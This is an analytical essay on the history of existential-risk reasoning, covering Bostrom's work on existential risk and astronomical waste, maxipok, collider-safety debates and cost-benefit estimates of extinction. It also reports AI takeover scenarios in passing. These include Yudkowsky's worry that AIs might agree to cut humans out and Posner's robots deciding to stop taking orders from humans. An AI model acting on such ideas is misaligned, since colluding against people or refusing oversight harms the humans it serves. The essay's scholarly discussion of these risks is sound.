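Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his analysis ruled out, which makes his forecast easier to check than most. In one of them, programmers push an AI to roughly human level, then to the level of a very clever person, then slightly beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without exploding. The years up to 2026 look much like the beginning of that outcome. But he expected the real explosion to start only when an AI could do AI research as well as the people in the field, so those years don't refute him.

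That condition is now much closer to being met. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so the loop that Yudkowsky described has partly closed. The strength of the loop is still hard to measure because the laboratories have also been buying far more chips every year, and faster progress could come from the chips, the AI's contributions, or both.

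A laboratory's lead could also matter much more if growth sped up. If capability doubles once a year, a laboratory that is six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubled every month, the same six months would make it 64 times as capable. The lead would shrink to a couple of weeks as growth sped up if Hanson's assumption about imitators holds, but not if Yudkowsky is right about how hard it is to share improvements. The close race of the past few years can't settle this, because it took place at the slower speed.

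It is too early to judge Hanson's main forecast, that within a century or so the world economy will start doubling every month or faster. But his 1998 model was wrong on a smaller point. It put the middle of the transition to industry in 2020, so growth should by now be rising towards a doubling every six years. Instead the economy has been growing by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

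Even if Hanson is right that no AI will get far ahead of the others, people might not keep up with AIs in general. Yudkowsky called this "a key weak point" in Hanson's case. He thought it would be trivial for AIs that didn't care about people to agree to cut the "statue-slow, defenseless" humans out of the system. Hanson expected people to live comfortably on what they owned, because emulations that robbed them would endanger the property rights that kept the peace among emulations. This protection works only if the machines can't or won't treat human property differently from their own under the law, and human governments have often taken one group's property while protecting everyone else's.

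## Nick Bostrom on existential risk and the size of the future, 2001 to 2003

Bostrom wrote two papers about disasters from which humanity could not recover. He argued that such disasters are likely enough to worry about, and that the loss would be far greater than the lives of the people who died in them. He was proposing an answer to the question of how much effort to put into preventing a disaster that may never happen, when poverty and disease are certain to kill millions of people every year. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate several years later, about how machines might overtake people, gave readers little help with that question.

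The first paper began as a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. Bostrom announced an expanded version in the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and a journal published *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) in March 2002. In the published paper, he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about risks that could end human history.

### What counts as an existential risk

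Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). The examples in this table are his.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

By an existential risk he meant a threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but humanity could recover from it, so it belongs among the endurable risks. He divided existential disasters into four classes and took some of the names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

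- **Bangs.** Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- **Crunches.** People survive but never become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. A world government might stop technological progress for good, for example.
- **Shrieks.** A posthuman world arrives, but it is a very poor one compared with what was possible. One person's mind, copied into a computer and improved, might take control and prevent anyone else from following.
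- **Whimpers.** A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what made it valuable. Competition might favour beings that work all the time over beings that play.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. If people lived happily on Earth for a million years without becoming posthuman, he would have to call that a disaster. Readers who would be content with such a future would count fewer outcomes as existential risks than he did.

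Bostrom ranked eleven bangs in rough order of probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down, and just ahead of engineered diseases. He gave it one paragraph, which used Yudkowsky's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a computer, and referred readers to Yudkowsky for more. A flawed superintelligence also came second among the shrieks. The third shriek included a small group using the first superintelligence to impose its own values on everyone. He thought a war between people and robots of roughly human ability, which the mass media often depicted, was extremely unlikely.

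The order was a guess that Bostrom offered mainly to start a discussion. The bacterium-sized robots at the top of his list still don't exist, while AI has advanced a great deal, so anyone ranking the risks today would have good reason to order them differently.

### Why ordinary precautions fail

People usually learn to manage a danger after it has harmed them. For example, investigators study a plane crash and engineers make later planes safer. Bostrom argued that nobody can learn about existential disasters this way, because the first would also be the last. People's instincts and institutions developed in response to epidemics, wars and accidents that humanity survived. He concluded that people may fear existential risks less than they should, and that somebody has to pay for precautions before anything goes wrong.

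This claim is slightly too strong. Bostrom himself noted that small asteroid impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. Small AI failures can also be informative, provided the dangerous systems fail in similar ways.

He also pointed out that protection against existential risk is a *public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a programme to prevent engineered epidemics costs £10 billion and is worth £100 billion to the people now alive. A country with 2 per cent of the world's population would get £2 billion of that, so it would lose money by paying for the programme alone. If every country waits for the others to pay, the programme won't be funded. Future generations would benefit most, but they can't vote or contribute, so even a fair agreement among living people would probably provide too little protection.

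Bostrom wanted countries to cooperate, but he supported using force against those that refused. He imagined that a laboratory had just built a machine for assembling products atom by atom, and that destructive nanobots were much easier to make than defences against them. If most countries accepted strict controls, he thought the others should face pressure first and then, if necessary, a pre-emptive strike, which he called "a responsibility that must not be abrogated".

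In Bostrom's example, doing nothing would very probably end in catastrophe, so the case for striking first is hard to reject. But real governments would have to act on subjective estimates, and a mistaken estimate would start a needless war. If the target had nuclear weapons, the strike could also lead to nuclear war, the second disaster on Bostrom's list.

### The 25 per cent estimate

Bostrom wrote that it "would be misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion, and very little in the paper supports that number.

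Bostrom described a direct method of estimating the total risk by giving each possible disaster a probability and adding up the probabilities. But he only ranked the disasters, and a ranking is compatible with almost any total. Nanotechnology could top the list with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone or with a 0.1 per cent chance.

He also considered four indirect kinds of evidence:

- We see no sign of alien civilisations, so some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, we will probably fail to take it. But it could easily be behind us, at the origin of life for instance, and Bostrom concluded that this argument reveals little.
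- If humanity has an enormous future, it is surprising that we find ourselves among the earliest people. According to the "doomsday argument", this is evidence that the future is short. Bostrom thought the argument did not apply to our actual situation.
- If advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulations of people like us, we are probably in one. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to suppose either that hardly any civilisation like ours gets so far, or that hardly any of those that do run such simulations. Bostrom found this pessimistic, but he did not turn it into a probability.
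- Psychologists had conflicting evidence about whether people overestimate or underestimate risks, although Bostrom suspected that people neglect disasters that would make a dull story.

None of this supports an estimate close to 25 per cent. Bostrom also set no time limit, unlike Leslie. For example, a 25 per cent risk spread evenly over a thousand years is less than 3 per cent a century.

As a fallback, Bostrom wrote that even a probability of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention, because so much is at stake. About six billion people were alive in 2002, so a 1 per cent chance that all of them die has an expected toll of 60 million, roughly as many as the Second World War killed. This argument, which Good had made earlier, is persuasive even for readers who care only about people now alive. It is a good reason to study the risks, but it doesn't show which of them people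 can do anything about.

### Maxipok and the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok* for people who want to help humanity as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He accepted that other moral aims exist, but thought people waste much of their effort on projects that mainly make them feel good.

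Maxipok is easy to confuse with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Suppose a government can spend its budget on either a party or safety research that would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent. Extinction is the worst outcome in both cases, but it is less bad if people have enjoyed a party first, so maximin favours the party. Maxipok favours the research because it raises the chance of an okay outcome from 80 to 90 per cent.

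Bostrom agreed with Joy's critics that nobody could completely stop a profitable technology, and a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons might be fatal. But he thought people could influence which inventions came first. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies, and called this *differential technological development*. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots before the nanobots. Reynolds had hoped that nanotechnology would become safer as it matured, whereas Bostrom wanted people to deliberately arrange the order in which technologies were developed.

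The principle is sensible, but it requires someone to recognise which technologies are dangerous. One of Bostrom's examples shows how hard that can be. Australian researchers were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, a project few people would have considered dangerous. They accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. They published their results, and other scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

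Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He wrote that its dangers are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". He argued that an early superintelligence could advise governments and help build defences against nanotechnology, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed for a possible exception if the best route to superintelligence is to copy a human brain into a computer, because nanotechnology would make that much easier.

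He repeated this argument for developing superintelligence quickly in his paperclip paper. Both versions have the same weakness, which is that the danger may shrink if people wait. If further research would make superintelligence safer, Bostrom's own principle implies that people should speed up that research and delay building superintelligence.

### Ten trillion stars

*Existential Risks* mentions future generations as one consideration among several. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how much their absence would cost. He started from the fact that stars are burning with nobody using their energy. If people will one day settle other star systems and live good lives there, each year of delay means that some of those lives never happen. He estimated the loss in four steps:

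1. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
2. Advanced computers built around a single star could carry out about 10⁴² operations a second.
3. A human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so one star could support 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ simulated minds.
4. All the stars together could support 10¹³ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for a hundred years, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

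For readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, Bostrom also supposed that ten billion biological people could live around each star. A century of delay then means 10²³ fewer lives, still more than ten trillion times the population of the Earth.

Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Suppose a civilisation in space would last a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of that time, whereas an existential disaster would lose all of it. Reducing the probability of disaster by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom wrote "over" 10 million, since galaxies last for several billion years. He concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Later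 writers followed his emphasis, and the encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* notes that they mostly use his title for the loss from never settling space, rather than the loss from delay.

Bostrom's inputs are extremely speculative. He took the estimate for computers built around stars from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury, and his estimates for the brain from Kurzweil, Moravec and an earlier paper of his own. But the choice between safety and speed does not depend on any of these estimates, only on how long civilisation would last. If each star could support only a thousand people, the losses from delay and from disaster would shrink in the same proportion, and cutting the risk of disaster by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 10 million years.

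The number of lives matters much more to someone choosing between existential risk and malaria. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make this comparison, using mosquito nets as a rough upper limit on the good a given sum can do in the near future. At about $5,000 per life saved, a billion dollars' worth of nets saves 200,000 people.

By 2013, Bostrom had a far more cautious estimate of the future, which left out space and computers. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A billion dollars then does as much good as the nets if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 50 billion. Bostrom claimed that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. The arithmetic is right (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ =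 10⁸), but it doesn't settle whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities, the problem that Pascal's mugging raised in 2007.

### If only existing people count

All these calculations count people who will never exist if humanity dies out, which many people think is a mistake. A couple who decide against having children have not harmed those children, because there is nobody to harm. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so extinction is bad mainly for the people who die in it.

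In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody, and thought the second would be many times worse. The loss of all future generations, rather than the extra deaths, can explain so large a difference.

Person-affecting views also have trouble with more ordinary policies. Bostrom noted that almost anything with a large effect on the future changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so which people are born. If a government ruins the world's farmland, the hungry people of 2300 can't complain that it made them worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise. Most people think the government would still have done wrong.

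Bostrom left this dispute open and worked out what someone with a person-affecting view should do. If nobody now alive will benefit from the settlement of space, extinction takes about 40 years from each of six billion people. In that case, he thought preventing it was very important, but about as important as fighting poverty and disease. However, he thought it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance to a breakthrough that let some people now alive survive for an astronomically long time. That possibility makes the expected loss from a disaster enormous again. It also makes it more important to reach the breakthrough quickly, because everyone who dies before then misses it.

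Bostrom (2026) developed this variant in detail more than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. If building the superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on what medicine can achieve. If people gained only 20 extra years, it would fall to 33 per cent.

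He then added the option of waiting while researchers made the machine safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives an optimal wait of a little over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would reduce it by almost two more percentage points. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, that reduction would justify a delay of more than 18 million years, but in the 2026 model it doesn't justify the extra year.

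The disagreement comes entirely from whether possible people count. Bostrom left the analysis that includes them for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

The mathematician Olle Häggström still objected, in *Full speed ahead!*, that Bostrom had chosen to publish this half of the analysis first, even though policymakers might act on it. He also thought nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complained that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

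The objection about consent is a good one, because a gamble can raise everyone's life expectancy without anyone having the right to impose it. Bostrom's own model suggests that people would disagree about the gamble, since the old and the sick have the most to gain from haste, while the young have more time to wait for a safer machine. He also granted that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. When he allowed for such caution, the recommended delays grew longer, but not dramatically.

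### How long would civilisation last?

The figure of 10 million years assumes that a civilisation that survives its present dangers will last about a billion years. If the risk of extinction is instead 20 per cent in every century, a civilisation that gets through this century can expect to survive four more on average (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4), or five counting this one. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point then adds 1 per cent of 500 years, or five years, to the civilisation's expected lifespan. Even removing this century's risk completely would add 100 years, because the next century would be as dangerous as before.

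This is a serious problem for the argument, because expecting a future of a billion years means believing that the risk will eventually fall to about one in ten million a century. People who think that the world is very dangerous, and will stay that way, therefore have less reason than optimists to care about the distant future. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, a billion dollars would have to lower this century's risk by 1 in 250,000 to match spending on mosquito nets, instead of 1 in 50 billion.

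Defenders of the argument reply that the danger is temporary. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested that we live in a "time of perils", when people can build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Settling space would help, since no war or asteroid could strike every star system at once. If the risk is 20 per cent in each of this century and the next, and 1 in 10,000 a century after that, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 8,000 years. That is far less than 10 million years, but still a very good reason to accept a few decades' delay for safety.

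Nobody has strong evidence that the risk will fall that far. Spreading through space would not protect people from every disaster on Bostrom's list, and it could bring about one of the disasters he calls whimpers, in which colonists compete so hard to expand that they use up all their resources on expansion.

A reader could also discount the future, as economists do, by valuing a benefit less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless future is worth only about as much as the next hundred years would be without discounting. One percentage point of risk then matters about as much as one year of delay. Bostrom followed the usual utilitarian practice of not discounting well-being. This seems right, because at 1 per cent a year one death today would count for more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

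Our extinction would waste less if other civilisations used the stars in our place. In a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, also titled *Astronomical Waste*, Peter (2007) praised Bostrom's paper and suggested that people who had not thought carefully about the absence of visible aliens might overestimate the chance of this. Bostrom had limited his estimate to one supercluster partly because we can be less sure that nobody else will reach a larger region first.

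### Would the future be good?

Bostrom's argument also requires future lives to be worth living on the whole. Good's warning that "the sign is uncertain" applies here too. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for preventing extinction depends largely on whether humanity's continued existence is desirable. He suggests that people's treatment of animals is a bad sign for how they might treat artificial minds that they regard as tools.

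*A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can predict whether distant lives will be happy, because people thrive only in particular conditions and technology changes those conditions faster than people learn to manage it. That is probably true, but uncertainty alone doesn't make the future worthless. If there is a 60 per cent chance of a good future and a 40 per cent chance of an equally bad one, survival has a fifth of the value of a certainly good future, and a fifth of an astronomical number is still astronomical. The astronomical waste argument fails only if bad futures are at least as likely as good ones, or so much worse that they outweigh the good ones despite being less likely.

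This uncertainty is also a reason to improve the future instead of only making sure there is one. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, widened the aim from reducing existential risk to shaping the general direction of civilisation over millions of years or more. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, uses the idea to argue directly against maxipok. In their main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable, through lost diversity and permanent authoritarian control.

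They split the effect of any choice into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, V is the value of the future if people avoid it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the choice. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the first part is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government makes things worse by 4 points overall, but maxipok recommends it, because a 5 per cent loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

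Bostrom had called maxipok a rule of thumb, so one counterexample does not refute it. In a passage MacAskill and Assadi quote, he argued that the rule works best when likely futures are either very good or very bad. He thought extinction fits this pattern, and that many civilisations above a certain standard might gradually approach the best possible future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator who controlled the world permanently might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about their paper, answers that most arrangements of this kind would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. That would make them existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

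The commenter's answer covers the dictator, but it works less well when rival groups divide up space and only some of them use their share well. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 per cent, and the groups that would use space well are set to get half of it. Raising their share from 50 to 55 per cent would do as much good as lowering the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points (0.8 × 5 = 0.08 × 50). Under maxipok, the larger share counts for nothing, since nobody would call a half-good future an existential disaster. MacAskill and Assadi think AI could soon make such divisions permanent, by enforcing a constitution indefinitely or by making it possible to settle space, but they do not show how anyone could reliably raise the share by five points.

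## Particle colliders and the price of an unlikely disaster, 1999 to 2008

Bostrom thought that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would deserve serious attention, and physicists were already arguing about a far smaller chance. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, and some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. Most experts thought this practically impossible. But over the next ten years a judge, an economist and several philosophers joined the argument, because it raised the question of how small such a risk must be before it is acceptable to ignore it.

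### The cosmic-ray argument

The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to examine the fears. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered three disasters. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might produce a negatively charged "strangelet", a speck of matter rich in strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary atoms. Such a strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it and grow, repeating this until it had consumed the Earth.

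The reviewers dismissed black holes by calculating that, even on very generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times too weak to form one. For the other two disasters they also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding in space for billions of years. If such collisions could destabilise empty space, one of them would have done so already, as Martin Rees and Piet Hut had worked out in 1983. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have happened close enough to affect us, and RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. The chance that RHIC would cause this disaster is therefore no more than about 2 in 10³⁶. Gold nuclei are rarer in space, so the limit for them is weaker, at 2 in 10²⁶.

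Strangelets were harder to rule out. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon since it formed without turning it into strange matter. But the matter they hit there is almost stationary, so a strangelet made in the collision would fly onwards and probably break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this difficulty by estimating the number of rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to happen often. However, this argument doesn't rule out short-lived strangelets. One that lasted a second, say, would decay long before it reached a star, but at RHIC it would have time to start growing.

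The limits therefore varied enormously with the assumptions. The last column of this table multiplies each one by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
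| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Jaffe and colleagues took the strongest limit very seriously, because they thought strangelets would form more easily at lower energies. But they relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last, those lumps to have a negative charge, and a collision to produce one. They thought each of these unlikely, and compared making a cold, dense strangelet in such a hot collision to producing an ice cube in a furnace.

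### From a small chance to 120 deaths

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought the reviewers had badly misjudged what their limits meant. Dar and colleagues had concluded from theirs that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit works out at 2 in a billion a year, which adds up to one expected disaster over that period. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers had claimed that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), they withdrew this claim after he criticised it, and in the revised version they declined to judge what risk would be acceptable. He complained that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

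Kent calculated the figures of 120 and 60,000 deaths. He argued that nobody would have let RHIC run if it were certain to kill 120 people, for example through a radiation leak. Most people are averse to risk, so a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as certainly killing the number of people that chance would kill on average. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

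Yet regulators reason in much the same way about smaller accidents. Kent cited British rules on nuclear waste, under which the risk of killing about five people must not exceed 1 in a million a year. To be equally strict about killing everyone, a government would have to keep the risk below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If it also counted future generations, assuming a population of ten billion for the next billion years, the limit would fall to 1 in 10²² a year.

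Kent stressed that these calculations give upper limits on RHIC's risk, not estimates of it, and that on accepted theory the true risk was zero. The figure of 120 deaths is only the highest that the evidence from exploding stars doesn't rule out, so it doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous. A reader who trusts the theory can accept everything Kent wrote about the limits and still be happy to switch the machine on. But the physicists had presented the limits as sufficient reassurance by themselves, and Kent was right that they weren't.

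Others defended the collider by comparing its risk with that of asteroid impacts, arguing that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than a natural one people already live with. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone built a dangerous machine, and he wanted experts with no stake in it to join the debate.

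Kent had some historical reason to worry about leaving the decision to the scientists in charge. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, told Kent through a colleague that Compton must have made up the figure "off the top of his head". About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so the figure implies that Compton would have accepted about 7,000 expected deaths.

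### Posner puts a price on extinction

Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge and a leading advocate of applying economics to law, wanted to weigh such a risk against the benefits of the research. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, reviewed Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and reconstructed its calculation for RHIC:

1. Extinction would kill six billion people. Posner doubled the number to allow for future lives, a tiny allowance by Bostrom's standards. At $50,000 a life, the loss is $600 trillion.
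2. Posner put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 million a year. The expected loss is then $60 million a year.
3. Over ten years, with later losses discounted at 3 per cent a year, this comes to about $500 million.
4. The research brings benefits of $250 million a year, or about $2.1 billion over the same period after discounting, and the collider costs $1.7 billion. Without the risk, it is worth about $400 million more than it costs.
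5. With the risk included, it is worth about $100 million less than it costs, so it should not run.

The value of a life in this calculation is unusually low. Economists usually estimate that value from what people pay to avoid small risks. In his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Posner explained that someone who will pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death values their life at $7 million ($70 ÷ 0.00001). In *Catastrophe* he cut the usual value drastically for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive.

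The adjustment also led Posner, strangely, to put a higher value on the loss of 1.5 billion people than on the loss of everybody. He considered an asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion, and because the chance of such a strike is greater than one in a million, he valued each life at $2 million. The total was $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everybody.

Posner's probability for RHIC was no firmer. He chose a number between the two teams' upper limits, and so treated an upper limit as the likely value. With the CERN team's own limit of 1 in 500 million a year, the risk costs about $10 million and the collider is worth running. With the strongest Brookhaven limit, the risk costs about $10,000. With Posner's probability and a value of $5 million per life, it costs about $50 billion. The benefits were also a guess. If they are $200 million a year instead of $250 million,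 the collider barely pays for itself even if it is perfectly safe. Parson concluded that it was "easy to make defensible changes" that reversed the answer.

Other critics objected to making the calculation at all. Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist, told The Harvard Crimson that the risk was so close to zero that weighing it against benefits "is not helpful". Mises Daily called the $600 trillion price an unintentional *reductio ad absurdum* of Posner's approach. That complaint is less convincing, because a government that decides how much to spend on preventing a disaster is implicitly putting a rough price on it.

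Posner used a method he called *inverse cost-benefit analysis*. It divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost, which gives roughly how likely the disaster would have to be to justify the spending. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on tracking dangerous asteroids. Dividing this by the $3 quadrillion loss gives about 1 in 750 million a year. The estimated chance of such an impact was about 1 in 250,000 a year, which is 3,000 times higher.

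This is a much better use of Posner's method than the RHIC calculation. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters, and the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the price put on a life were a hundred times too high. Parson agreed that governments should spend more on asteroids but pointed out that the method can't show how much more. If no available measure would reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is nothing, however terrible the disaster would be.

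### Posner and Rees on other dangers

Posner also wrote about intelligent machines, apparently without knowing of any earlier writer on the subject except Kurzweil. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, published by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky had helped to found, collects the main passages. Posner expected robots of more than human intelligence in "decades, not centuries", and thought people might then become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". Like Omohundro later, he thought a machine could be destructive without being conscious or having emotions. But he also imagined robots that became self-aware and decided to stop taking orders from a less intelligent species, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried more about the goals a machine would have from the start.

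Posner made no calculation for AI. According to Parson, he set superintelligent machines aside because they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advance. He also had no particular AI project to evaluate that was comparable to RHIC. But a distant danger can still deserve early work, as Good had argued in 1970.

Rees was far more pessimistic than Posner. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he put the odds that civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than 50 per cent. Bostrom (2009) listed this with Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction, and noted that Posner gave no number but rated the risk "significant". Rees had helped to show that colliders would not destabilise empty space, so he did not treat every imaginable disaster as likely. He based his estimate on a judgement about many dangers together, especially the misuse of biology, without a calculation like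 the one for cosmic rays.

### Two and a half dollars for a year of life

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny calculated how much protection a given sum would buy, using asteroids as his example. The Lifeboat Foundation, which he advised, reported his result as about $2.50 for each year of life saved. He assumed that a defence system would be 50 per cent effective, as AI Impacts notes in *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*.

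Some round figures show how the price can be so low. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance this century of an impact that kills everyone, and that a $20 billion system would halve it. If Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for another 1.6 million years, extinction would eliminate 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. Halving the risk would save 8 billion years of life on average (0.0000005 × 1.6 × 10¹⁶), at $2.50 each.

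Nearly all of that benefit goes to people in the distant future. If only the next hundred years counted, the same system would save 500,000 years of life on average, at $40,000 per year of life. Rich countries often pay that much for medical treatment, so the system might still be worth building, but it would no longer be an extraordinary bargain. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes a separate argument by Matheny, that the usual valuations of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation.

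### When the safety argument is wrong

Kent and Posner both started from the probabilities in the safety reviews. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, argued that such numbers leave something out. A review can calculate the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote the full probability as:

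P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

X means that the disaster happens, and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A), the number the review gives, is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. P(X|not-A) is the probability of disaster if the argument contains a serious flaw.

Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion, and its readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, they put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000. The total is then

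0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the reviewers went back to their computers and lowered their figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do. The argument from exploding stars takes about thirty steps, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 per cent. Experts make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of four to eight megatons of TNT, but it produced fifteen because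 they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

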